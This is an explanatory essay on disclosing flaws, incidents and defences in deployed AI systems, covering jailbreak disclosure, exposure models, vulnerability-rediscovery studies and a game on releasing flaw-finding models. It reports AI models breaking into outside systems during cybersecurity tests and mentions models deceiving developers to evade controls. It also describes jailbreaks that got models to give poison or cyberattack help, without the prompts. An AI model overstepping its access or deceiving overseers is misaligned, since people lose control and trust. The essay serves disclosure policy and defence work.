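# The Costs of Withholding Safety Information and Defensive Research About Deployed AI Systems

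## What safety information is withheld, from whom, and why?

Safety-relevant information about an AI system is knowledge of a flaw, incident, test result or defence that would help someone reduce harm from a system in use. Developers, governments and researchers often have such knowledge when the people exposed to the system do not. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot with several million users will give detailed help with making a poison if a request is worded in a particular way. The company that runs the chatbot can act on the finding. Other companies whose chatbots may have the same weakness would also want to know, as would the police and parents whose children use the chatbot for homework. But the information would also be useful to someone planning a poisoning, so the researcher has to decide whom to tell and how much to tell them.

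The researcher has found a flaw, which here means any property of a deployed system that lets it cause harm or lets people misuse it. This flaw is a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. It would be a universal jailbreak if it worked across many kinds of harmful request. Universal jailbreaks are not rare. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

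The term "flaw" is deliberately broad. Security engineers mostly speak of vulnerabilities, but *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) made an early case for looking beyond them because flaws in machine-learning models raise distinct problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition doesn't require an attack, so a chatbot that gives bad mental-health advice to a sincere, unhappy user has a flaw, even if no one has been harmed yet.

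### Four kinds of information

Flaws get most of the attention, but incidents are a separate kind of information, which Longpre and colleagues define as real-world events that resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. In May 2026, for example, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests by one vendor, Irregular. According to the reconstruction in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular told the developers in late July, and the four companies then announced the incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last. Much of the coverage treated the breakouts as unrelated. OpenAI traced its own incidents to a misconfigured test environment, which had live internet access although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

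Constantin comments that four labs losing control of four models would point to a problem with capability, whereas one misconfigured environment points to a problem with managing suppliers. That seems right about the causes, though the break-ins were real either way. The missing fact, that all four cases were the same issue, was small. Journalists had connected three of the four companies to the vendor by August, but Irregular confirmed the common issue only in September. Until then, anyone drafting rules had good reason to address the wrong problem.

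The third kind of withheld information is test results. Developers know what safety problems came up while they were building a model and how it performed on their internal evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that much of this stays inside the company. Some of this information now reaches governments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law provides a confidential channel for these summaries, so the public does not see them.

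Developers can also withhold defensive methods, such as a filter that catches a class of attacks or a way of training a model to resist tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that removing harmful examples from a model's training data can be ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may reduce the model's useful abilities. Researchers published that finding, but a company that made the same discovery and kept it secret for a competitive advantage would be withholding safety information as much as one that hid a jailbreak, though few people would think to object.

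Countermeasure research looks for weaknesses or builds defences to prevent harm. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it is useful for attack as well as defence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer learns before release that a model is good at attacking computers, and the government and developers then use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure. This only works if somebody tells the government in time. A common compromise with dual-use material is gated access, which gives a powerful tool or finding only to approved users.

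### Who does not know

Safety information is sometimes withheld from developers. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they find, so companies cannot fix them, and that others tell only one of the affected developers. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving a report do not by default pass it on, so the finder of a widely shared flaw has to notify every affected company alone.

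Safety information may be withheld from the firms that build products on developers' models, and from the users of those products, who may not know whose model they are talking to. It may also be withheld from defenders, such as security teams and government agencies, whose job is to limit the damage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that early notice is valuable because each of these groups can act on it. For example, a government can strengthen a weak point in society, and a company that rents out computing power can tighten its own security.

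Under California's SB 53, the government can receive safety information that the public has no right to request. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Each report gives the date, a short, plain description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. Officials may share the reports with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law exempts them from California's public-records act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

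These groups need different information. The developer needs the exact wording that triggers the poison flaw in order to repair it. A school choosing a homework helper has no use for the wording, but it needs to know that the safeguards failed and whether they work now. The researcher therefore faces a separate decision for each audience, and much of the argument over disclosure goes wrong by treating these as a single decision about whether to publish.

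### One flaw from discovery to repair

The standard procedure in software security is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a system about a flaw first, and the public after a fix or a deadline. The agreed period in which everyone keeps the flaw from the public is called the embargo. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such arrangements since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

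Suppose the chatbot launches with the poison flaw on 1 March, and the researcher finds it on 1 June. Probing a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so the researcher may fear a ban or a lawsuit and tell no one. A safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith, is meant to remove that fear. If the researcher does report the flaw on 8 June, but only to the company, its competitors won't learn about it.

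Someone then has to read and check the report, and the researcher may not be told if this doesn't happen. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a report of a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of chemical-weapon guidance, and received only an automated reply. But suppose the chatbot company does check the report and changes its servers on 1 August. The change protects only the people using the company's own chatbot, and the company may not tell anyone about it. The researcher publishes an account on 1 September. The developer of a homework app that runs an older copy of the model on its own machines learns of the flaw from that account and updates the app on 1 October.

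The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can exploit a flaw and the people at risk have no fix. It lasted five months for the chatbot's direct users, from March to August, and seven months for the app's users. Nobody had found the flaw during the first three months, so withholding information can explain only part of the exposure. If the company had warned the app on 1 August, and the app had again needed a month, its users would have been safe on 1 September, one month earlier than they were. Whether that month mattered depends on whether anyone with bad intentions knew how to exploit the flaw by then, perhaps through rediscovery, which is a second party finding the same flaw independently.

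CERT/CC places deployment last because the owner of ordinary software usually has to learn that a fix exists and then install it. A company that hosts its own chatbot can reverse the order and fix the flaw for everyone before announcing it. Publication can also come before any fix. The British security firm Mindgard told the Chinese developer Moonshot AI about a jailbreak in its Kimi models in late July 2026, then published a description in September that left out key technical details. According to Geekweek's *Złamano zabezpieczenia Moonshot AI. Modele Kimi zaczęły planować cyberataki i groźne działania*, Moonshot confirmed that it was reviewing the findings only after the description was published.

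### The motives for secrecy

Two things help in judging a reason for silence: whom it protects, and when it runs out.

Giving a company time to fix a flaw is a good reason to withhold information temporarily. While the company is repairing a chatbot that can be prompted to explain how to make poison, publishing the prompt would mostly help poisoners, but this reason no longer applies once the repair is in place. Fear of misuse can remain a reason for longer, since some systems are never repaired. It is a strong reason to withhold the working method but a much weaker reason to hide that a flaw exists, although even a hint about where to look can save an attacker some effort.

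Withholding for national security is harder to classify. Governments sometimes learn of software flaws that the maker has not discovered ("zero-days") and keep them secret for their own use. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes the worry that people who run the software stay open to attack in the meantime. The secrecy may protect the country, but the people who bear the risk did not agree to it and may not be the ones who benefit, and there is no scheduled repair after which the secrecy ends.

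Trade secrecy mainly benefits the company that holds the secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts protecting intellectual property and competitive advantage as legitimate reasons for disclosing little about training data, and adds that secrecy can improve a model's security. It also notes that this secrecy can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. There is a decent argument that trade secrecy benefits the public indirectly, because a firm that cannot protect its methods has less reason to pay for developing them. That argument supports withholding how a product works, but it is much weaker when the secret is that the product is dangerous.

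Withholding information to limit liability or protect a reputation benefits almost no one but the holder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." They suspect a similar motive behind SpaceXAI's silence, but the evidence is thin, and they partly concede that an understaffed inbox would look the same from outside. Their case on reputation is easier to make. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so each confirmed jailbreak undermines that claim, and some companies make testers sign non-disclosure agreements that still apply after the flaw is fixed.

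In practice, the motives for withholding information are mixed. Under SB 53, California officials must consider trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity when deciding how much to reveal about an incident. If they withhold information, readers cannot tell which of these was the reason.

### How model flaws differ from software bugs

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by finding and correcting the faulty lines in code that a person wrote. A model's behaviour has no such lines to correct because it comes from the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

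Longpre and Appel describe flaws in general-purpose AI systems as "transferable", meaning that a weakness in one system is often present in similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests this is because models from separate companies seem to process information in similar ways. So a private report to one company can leave the others exposed, and a company that fixes its own model and then publishes the details may be publishing a working attack on its competitors' models. Ordinary software has a similar problem because many products share components, but an engineer can look up which products contain a faulty one. To find out which AI models share a flaw, someone has to test them.

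A fix may also be partial. Developers train models to resist attacks using examples of attacks that worked, and attackers then look for new ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives that as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They could both be right, because blocking a known class of attack is easier than making a model resist every attack. Either way, a developer cannot train a model on examples it never receives. Partial fixes also make it unclear when an embargo should end, since it is supposed to last until the flaw is fixed. Most companies have not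 said how they approach these problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies.

The last difference concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back afterward. An update helps only the downstream users who choose to install it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misuse but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The exposure window for a flaw in an open-weight model may therefore never fully close. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models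 by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

### Withholding, failing to notice, and restricting research

Withholding means knowing safety-relevant information and not passing it to people who could act on it. Not knowing is a different failure, but outsiders can easily confuse the two. For example, Irregular's tests went wrong in May, and the developers heard in late July. If Irregular understood in May what had happened, it withheld the information for two months, but if it only worked this out in July, it told them promptly and the fault lies in its monitoring. Developers of open-weight models often can't avoid not knowing, because they cannot see what people do with the weights after download, as Tse and colleagues point out. Fear of liability makes the distinction less clear,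 because it gives a company a reason to avoid finding out.

Restricting what other people may study can keep safety information from being discovered at all. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms can deter researchers from looking for flaws. If the person who would have found the chatbot's poison flaw on 1 June reads the terms and works on something else, the flaw stays in the chatbot. A law requiring the company to disclose every flaw it knew of would not help the chatbot's users, because the company would not know about this one.

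## When does silence do more harm than disclosure?

Suppose the researcher ignores the terms of service and finds the chatbot's poison flaw. If the researcher keeps quiet, attackers learn nothing from the discovery, but the flaw remains and one of them may find it independently. If the researcher publishes, the company will probably fix the flaw faster, but attackers will have the method until it does. The choice depends mostly on how quickly attackers would find the flaw without help and how long the company takes to fix it.

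### An exposure model

Call the rate at which attackers rediscover the flaw r, and the number of months until the fix F. With r at 0.1 a month, attackers need ten months on average. Assume that the rate never changes, and that attackers use the flaw from the day they find it until the day of the fix. If everyone who knows about the flaw stays silent, the chance that attackers have it by month t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole period gives the expected months of exploitation:

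F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r

The term after the first minus sign is the average time during which attackers don't yet know about the flaw. Publication removes that time, so attackers know about the flaw for all F months. But publication can also shorten F, which is the main argument for publishing.

Take three policies. Under silence, nobody tells the company, and the flaw lasts 24 months, until the company happens to replace the model. Under private notice, the researcher tells only the company, which needs 3 months, and both keep an embargo until then. Under publication, the company is embarrassed and needs only 1 month. The expected months of exploitation are:

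| Policy | r = 0.001 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (fix after 24 months) | 0.29 | 14.9 | 23 |
| Private notice (fix after 3 months) | 0.0045 | 0.41 | 2.05 |
| Publication (fix after 1 month) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, but some of the pattern would hold with other values. Private notice beats silence in every column because the only difference is a shorter wait for the fix. When rF is small, exposure is roughly rF²/2, so halving the repair time cuts exposure to about a quarter. Silence beats publication only when rediscovery is very slow. Here, the two break even when attackers need about 23 years on average to find the flaw, which is a strong assumption for one that a researcher found by prompting a chatbot.

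Private notice and publication are closer, and they break even when attackers need about three and a half months. The longest embargo a researcher could accept before immediate publication would have been better gets shorter as rediscovery gets faster, from about 45 months at r = 0.001 to a little under five months at r = 0.1 and less than two months at r = 1.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models disclosure as a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In that game, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, an announcement mostly saves the hacker that effort.

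### When the announcement brings the attacks

The exposure model gives a month of exploitation by one gang the same weight as a month of exploitation by everybody, but publication usually brings more attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. If a month of public exploitation does twice the damage of a month of private exploitation, publication's figure in the table rises from 1 to 2, and its advantage at r = 1 almost disappears.

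Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, took this worry much further, and doubted that reporting ordinary software flaws did any good even when the maker had a fix ready. Imagine that a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maker releases a fix and an announcement together, and attackers go after everyone who is slow to install the fix. Call that damage Cpub. If the researcher says nothing, there may be no damage at all. But with probability p, attackers find the flaw and exploit it privately, at a cost of Cpriv, until somebody notices. The maker then announces it, and Cpub follows anyway. So disclosure lowers the expected damage only if

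p(Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If the public wave of attacks does 10 units of damage and the private one does 2, p has to be above 83%.

Rescorla thought p was usually far lower. If researchers and attackers were searching a small pool of flaws, they would often find the same ones, and the pool would shrink as software aged. Rescorla traced 1,391 flaws in a public database back to the releases that introduced them and found only weak signs of shrinkage. The estimate most favorable to depletion was a half-life of about two and a half years (another passage in the paper says three and a half), and the data were also consistent with no shrinkage at all. Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, delay has some value because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. If society discounts future harm by 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only when discovery by attackers does at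 least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher. At a discount rate of 12% a year, it must do at least 52% more harm.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people find flaws in random order. When Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list in 2004 that the bugs one person finds are very often the bugs others find, Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* reported that the pool of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system did shrink. A larger data set later showed that the decline was slower and began later than that first analysis had predicted.

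For AI, though, it matters more whether the fix ends the danger. In the exposure model it does, while in Rescorla's model the danger peaks after the fix is released, because attackers see the announcement before users get the fix. A chatbot that the company can repair for everyone at once is much closer to the exposure model. Cpub is near zero as long as the details that would help attack other companies' models stay private, and even a small p justifies telling the company. Rescorla noted that automatic patching would similarly lower Cpub and make disclosure look better. Open-weight models, which users have to update themselves, are closer to the case Rescorla described.

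### Setting a deadline

Neither model explains what determines the repair time. In practice the company chooses it, and most of the people harmed by a slow repair are outside the company. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, that sets a protected period before it publishes a flaw, and a vendor that then decides when to release a patch. The best deadline falls between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, and is long enough for the vendor to build the patch but short enough to make the vendor start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that ninety days, with a possible extension of thirty, has become the norm in the software industry.

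The exposure model shows how much harm the deadline can prevent. If a company receives a private report and does nothing for two years, the report has the same effect as silence, and at r = 0.1 the expected exploitation rises from 0.41 months to 14.9. A researcher who gets only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did from SpaceXAI, has reason to fear this. But a deadline can also be too short. If the researcher publishes after a week and the repair takes three months, attackers have the method for nearly all of that time.

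A disclosure deadline works because the company believes the researcher will publish. But the company also knows that a responsible researcher won't publish instructions for getting an AI system's help with chemical weapons, so the threat is weakest for the flaws where a quick repair matters most. The researcher can still threaten to announce that the flaw exists and that the company has not fixed it.

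### Who learns more

The same disclosure can teach attackers a great deal and defenders almost nothing, or the reverse. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military's warning that loose lips sink ships. He considered separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Openness improves security when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, as the programmers' slogan implies. When it helps attackers a lot and defenders little, the military's warning applies and secrecy is better. Swire called the case where disclosure helps both "information sharing" and the case where it helps neither "the public domain". The model ranks each effect as high or low without attaching numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004)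 pointed out, so it is more useful for classifying cases than for deciding close ones.

A working jailbreak belongs under information sharing, which is a good reason to send it to developers and nobody else.

Swire also explained why secrecy protects computers less well than it protects military bases. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the next one has heard about it and walks around. Attackers can probe a computer system repeatedly with little effort and tell each other what they learn, so they soon discover its hidden defenses. This applies fairly strongly to chatbots, where a failed attempt takes a few seconds of typing. A company that relies on nobody knowing how its safeguards work should expect them to become less effective over time. Swire made an exception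 for surveillance, because a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. A company's monitoring for suspicious accounts is more like the camera, so the case for keeping its details secret is stronger.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defence most when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to make them act. That describes the users of an open-weight model rather well, but it also describes the people who patch slowly, whom Rescorla expected an announcement to hurt. The same announcement can be the only warning some users get and still hurt others who don't act on it.

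### When there is no patch

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against adopting the practices of software security. They were responding to the debate over OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to delay the full release of GPT-2, a model that could write passable fake news. Critics of the delay argued that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Security researchers make similar arguments for publishing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that those arguments work for software because it is unusually easy to repair. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it can spread over the internet automatically.

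Misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses in society that no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Detecting the fakes would only partly solve the problem, because a detector would have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people, and attackers can train their systems against it. The researchers who built Grover, a model that generated fake news articles, found that the articles its detector had missed were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

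In the exposure model, a flaw with no patch has the same time until a fix, F, under every policy. If nothing will fix it for 24 months, publication leads to 24 months of exploitation and silence leads to 14.9 months at r = 0.1, so withholding the method does less harm at any rate of rediscovery. Warning people about the danger can still reduce harm. A bank that learns that criminals can clone voices can start calling customers back on a known number without knowing how the cloning works.

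Some attackers will find a flaw anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a finding but could not make it themselves. A government's hackers might rediscover the chatbot's poison flaw within a month, while an angry amateur never would. A single value of r does not capture this difference. Defenders differ too, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that the big platforms employ many AI researchers and may not need the publication. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, since everyone in a field can say so at once. They advise choosing the rule one would want the whole field to follow.

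"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. It considers research papers and leaves aside the other benefits of open science. Its framework gives a more mixed answer for reports of flaws in deployed models. One of its tests is whether somebody can impose a solution centrally, and a company that hosts a chatbot often can. The pessimistic conclusion fits cloned voices and mass-produced propaganda much better than it fits a jailbreak of a model run by a known company.

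### *The Oracle's Gambit*

AI developers now partly control the rate of rediscovery, which the analysis so far has taken as given. A model that is good at finding flaws raises r for attackers who can use it and shortens F for defenders who can. Landolt and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure relied on three conditions: attackers did not already know the flaw, makers could patch it before attackers rediscovered it, and attackers needed time to work out the flaw from the patch. AI weakens all three, so Landolt and colleagues ask when to release the model that finds flaws instead of when to reveal a flaw.

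Their game has three players: an AI lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab moves first and commits to a policy the others can see, which makes this a Stackelberg game, or one with a leader and followers. The lab can release its new model to everyone immediately, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender immediately and to the adversary some number of weeks later. The defender and the adversary then compete over one to three flaws for up to 48 weeks, each taking one action a week without knowing the other's choice for that week.

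The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The adversary has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also try to reverse-engineer it. The chance that each attempt at detection, writing or testing succeeds depends on which model the player has. Landolt and colleagues solve the game from the last week back to the first for each possible policy. The lab then picks the policy with the best result for the defender after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

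The main finding is that the defender gains from having a better model than the adversary, but gains very little when both get the same better model. At the estimated success rates, when both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, a strong Anthropic model, the adversary needs about 7 weeks on average to detect a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the adversary has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the adversary needs nearly 12 weeks and the defender ships first. Speeding up both sides together leaves the adversary ahead, and users still take 9 weeks to install the patch because a better model doesn't speed up installation.

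In the full game, when both sides moved from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's loss fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week-long attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. Keeping the adversary one model behind cut the loss to 9.47 and the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the adversary's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but this explains only part of it. By the same arithmetic, if both sides have GPT-4o, the defender ships after about 35 weeks and the adversary is ready after about 39. The adversary is faster only with the newer models, which have improved more quickly at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches. If a future model improved mainly at patching, releasing it to both sides might help the defender.

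For the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start for the defender was 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. Anthropic did give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates within their margins of uncertainty, a head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials for each of the four model upgrades they examined.

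The case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. The success rates are estimates from GPT-5.1, which played five experts converting benchmark results into weekly odds. The model also assumes that a lab loses one-twentieth as much from each week of delay as a defender loses from a week of attack on an unpatched flaw. A lab with rivals close behind might expect a much larger loss, which would shorten the window in the model. Landolt and colleagues concede that the window a lab prefers may be shorter than the one best for society.

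The game also has a single defender, who gets the model on the first day, and an adversary who cannot get it early. In reality, the lab has to choose which defenders to admit. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may be left out, and would have no better tools than the attackers during the early-access period. Each extra partner also adds another way the model could leak. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that a government coordinator collect reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to defenders before the public learned of them. Warnings would reach more defenders this way than through one lab's list of partners, but a warning is less useful to a defender than access to the model.

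### What the models leave out

The exposure model assumes that a fix protects everyone, but some people can't install one. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a flaw in master-key locks, published in 2003, for which the finder knew no simple and complete remedy except giving up master keys. Suppose a fifth of a model's users run copies that will stay unrepaired for the full 24 months, and the developer fixes the rest after three. At r = 0.1, average exploitation across all users is 3.3 months if the developer keeps the details secret after the fix, and 4.6 months if it publishes them. At r = 1 it is about 6.2 months either way, because attackers have almost certainly found the flaw already. The usual practice of publishing after the fix therefore hurts people who cannot patch, but only when rediscovery is slow. If rediscovery is fast, secrecy gives them almost no protection, while a public warning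 at least lets them switch the system off.

A fix can also reveal the flaw. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers took patches apart to see what they repaired, and Landolt and colleagues report that the time this takes has fallen from days or weeks to hours. If users need two months to install a fix and attackers can identify the flaw from it on the first day, private notice at r = 0.1 does as much harm as 2.4 months of exploitation instead of 0.41. *The Oracle's Gambit* is the only one of these models that lets attackers choose to work out flaws from patches. With two flaws and users who were slow to install patches, attackers developed up to 54% of their exploits this way. A company that repairs a hosted chatbot has an advantage because it releases no file for attackers to compare with the old one. The developer of an open-weight model has to publish the repaired weights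 while the old ones are still in circulation.

Finally, the person deciding whether to keep a secret has to guess r, which is hard because attackers don't announce their discoveries. A rate estimated from past experience may also be too low once attackers have better AI tools. The holder may also want to guess low: Swire argued that companies with monopoly power and government agencies both tend to keep more secret than is good for society. Someone who believes that r is 0.001 when it is really 0.1 expects silence to allow nine days of exploitation, when it will actually allow well over a year.

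Silence can also do more harm than disclosure when r is uncertain. If there is a 90% chance that r is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 1, silence leads to about 2.6 months of exploitation on average, nearly all of it from the case where r is 1. Publication leads to 1 month, and telling the developer privately leads to about 0.2 months if the developer acts on the report.

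## What do decades of software flaws show?

Companies and coordination centres have kept dated records of software flaws for decades, so researchers can measure some of the quantities that were only assumptions in the exposure model. They have estimated how much sooner a company repairs a flaw once the public knows about it, how long attackers use a flaw before anyone notices, and how often two people find the same one. These studies are all observational, because nobody randomly chooses which flaws to publish and which to keep secret.

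### Publicity and the speed of repair

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how fast vendors released patches with and without public disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days, or about 35 days in the version they published in 2010.

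If a vendor's chance of finishing a patch were the same every day, the 2006 figures would imply an average wait of about 50 days without disclosure and 21 days with it. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects were faster than companies with closed code. Vendors were faster when CERT/CC handled the flaw, perhaps because it had better contacts with them or sent them useful analysis. So a good coordinator may be able to achieve some of the speed that people credit to publicity.

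The flaws date from the early 2000s, and the size of the effect is open to dispute. In 2016, Shape of Code, a blog about software data, plotted how long the flaws in this research survived and used the plot to question the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But a raw plot can't settle the matter, because researchers may report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors may hurry to fix them. Private reports would then get quick patches because the flaws are dangerous, not because they are secret. Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of severity separately, which helps, but the records may not show everything that made one flaw more urgent than another.

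### Attacks before and after disclosure

Secret exploitation is harder to measure because the victims don't know about it. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for it afterwards in the records of the antivirus company Symantec, where they worked. Since February 2008, Symantec had been recording the programs, harmless or not, that 11 million customers' computers downloaded. Once a flaw became public and Symantec had identified malicious files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched these records for those files. If a computer had downloaded one before the disclosure date, they concluded that attackers had been using the flaw while it was still secret.

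They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously reported as being attacked before disclosure. The secret attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days, and about half went on for 8 months or more. These durations are probably underestimates, since some attacks may have begun before the records did. Attacks using 14 of the 18 flaws each reached fewer than 50 of the 11 million computers, although attacks using three others reached between 20,000 and 1.5 million.

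The number of attacks rose after disclosure, by a factor of 2 for one flaw and up to 100,000 for another. Both secrecy and disclosure therefore led to harm. Attackers could exploit the secret flaws for most of a year against a few chosen targets that had almost no defence, and after disclosure many more attackers went after anyone who had not installed the patch.

The rise is believable, but its size is not a good measure of the harm that disclosure does. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by Symantec's antivirus software afterwards. Symantec could write detection rules much more easily once a flaw was public, so part of the increase may come from better detection. The software presumably also stopped many of the attacks it detected, whereas the earlier ones had gone unnoticed. Attackers already knew how to exploit all 18 flaws before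 disclosure, so the study can't show what happens when a researcher announces a flaw that no attacker has found.

By their own count, Bilge and Dumitras also missed 24 of the 31 secretly exploited flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years, though their yearly figures for reported flaws add up to 43. Their method could not find attacks through websites or most attacks hidden in documents, and it often failed when attackers kept altering their files.

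Attackers may also speed up when they expect a flaw to become public. In 2011, whoever broke into the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations during the two weeks before the flaw it exploited was disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras read this as an attempt to use the flaw as much as possible while it still worked. If so, rumours of a coming announcement can lead to more attacks even before the announcement.

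### Two estimates of rediscovery

Anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret needs to know how likely someone else is to find it. Two 2017 studies gave very different estimates.

For the RAND report, Ablon and Bogart obtained data from a private group, which they called BUSBY, that finds flaws and builds working attacks, or exploits, from them. They checked how many of those flaws other people had since made public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead searched the records of four open-source projects: the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, which was true of 12.7% of the flaws overall.

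| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207, from one private group | 2,679, from four open-source projects |
| Years | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counts | Someone else makes the private flaw public | A second party reports the flaw to the project |
| Within 90 days | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Within a year | 5.76% | 10.2% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

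Much of the difference comes from the flaws themselves. BUSBY's flaws were ones it could turn into working attacks, and about 60% were in closed software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that the projects rated high or critical (and medium, for OpenSSL), but some of these would have been hard to exploit. A collection of reports from the public will also contain more flaws that are easy to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, gave Herr and colleagues figures that fit this explanation if minor flaws are easier to find. The most severe flaws in its data had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, while the next two levels had rates of 28.1% and 25.8%.

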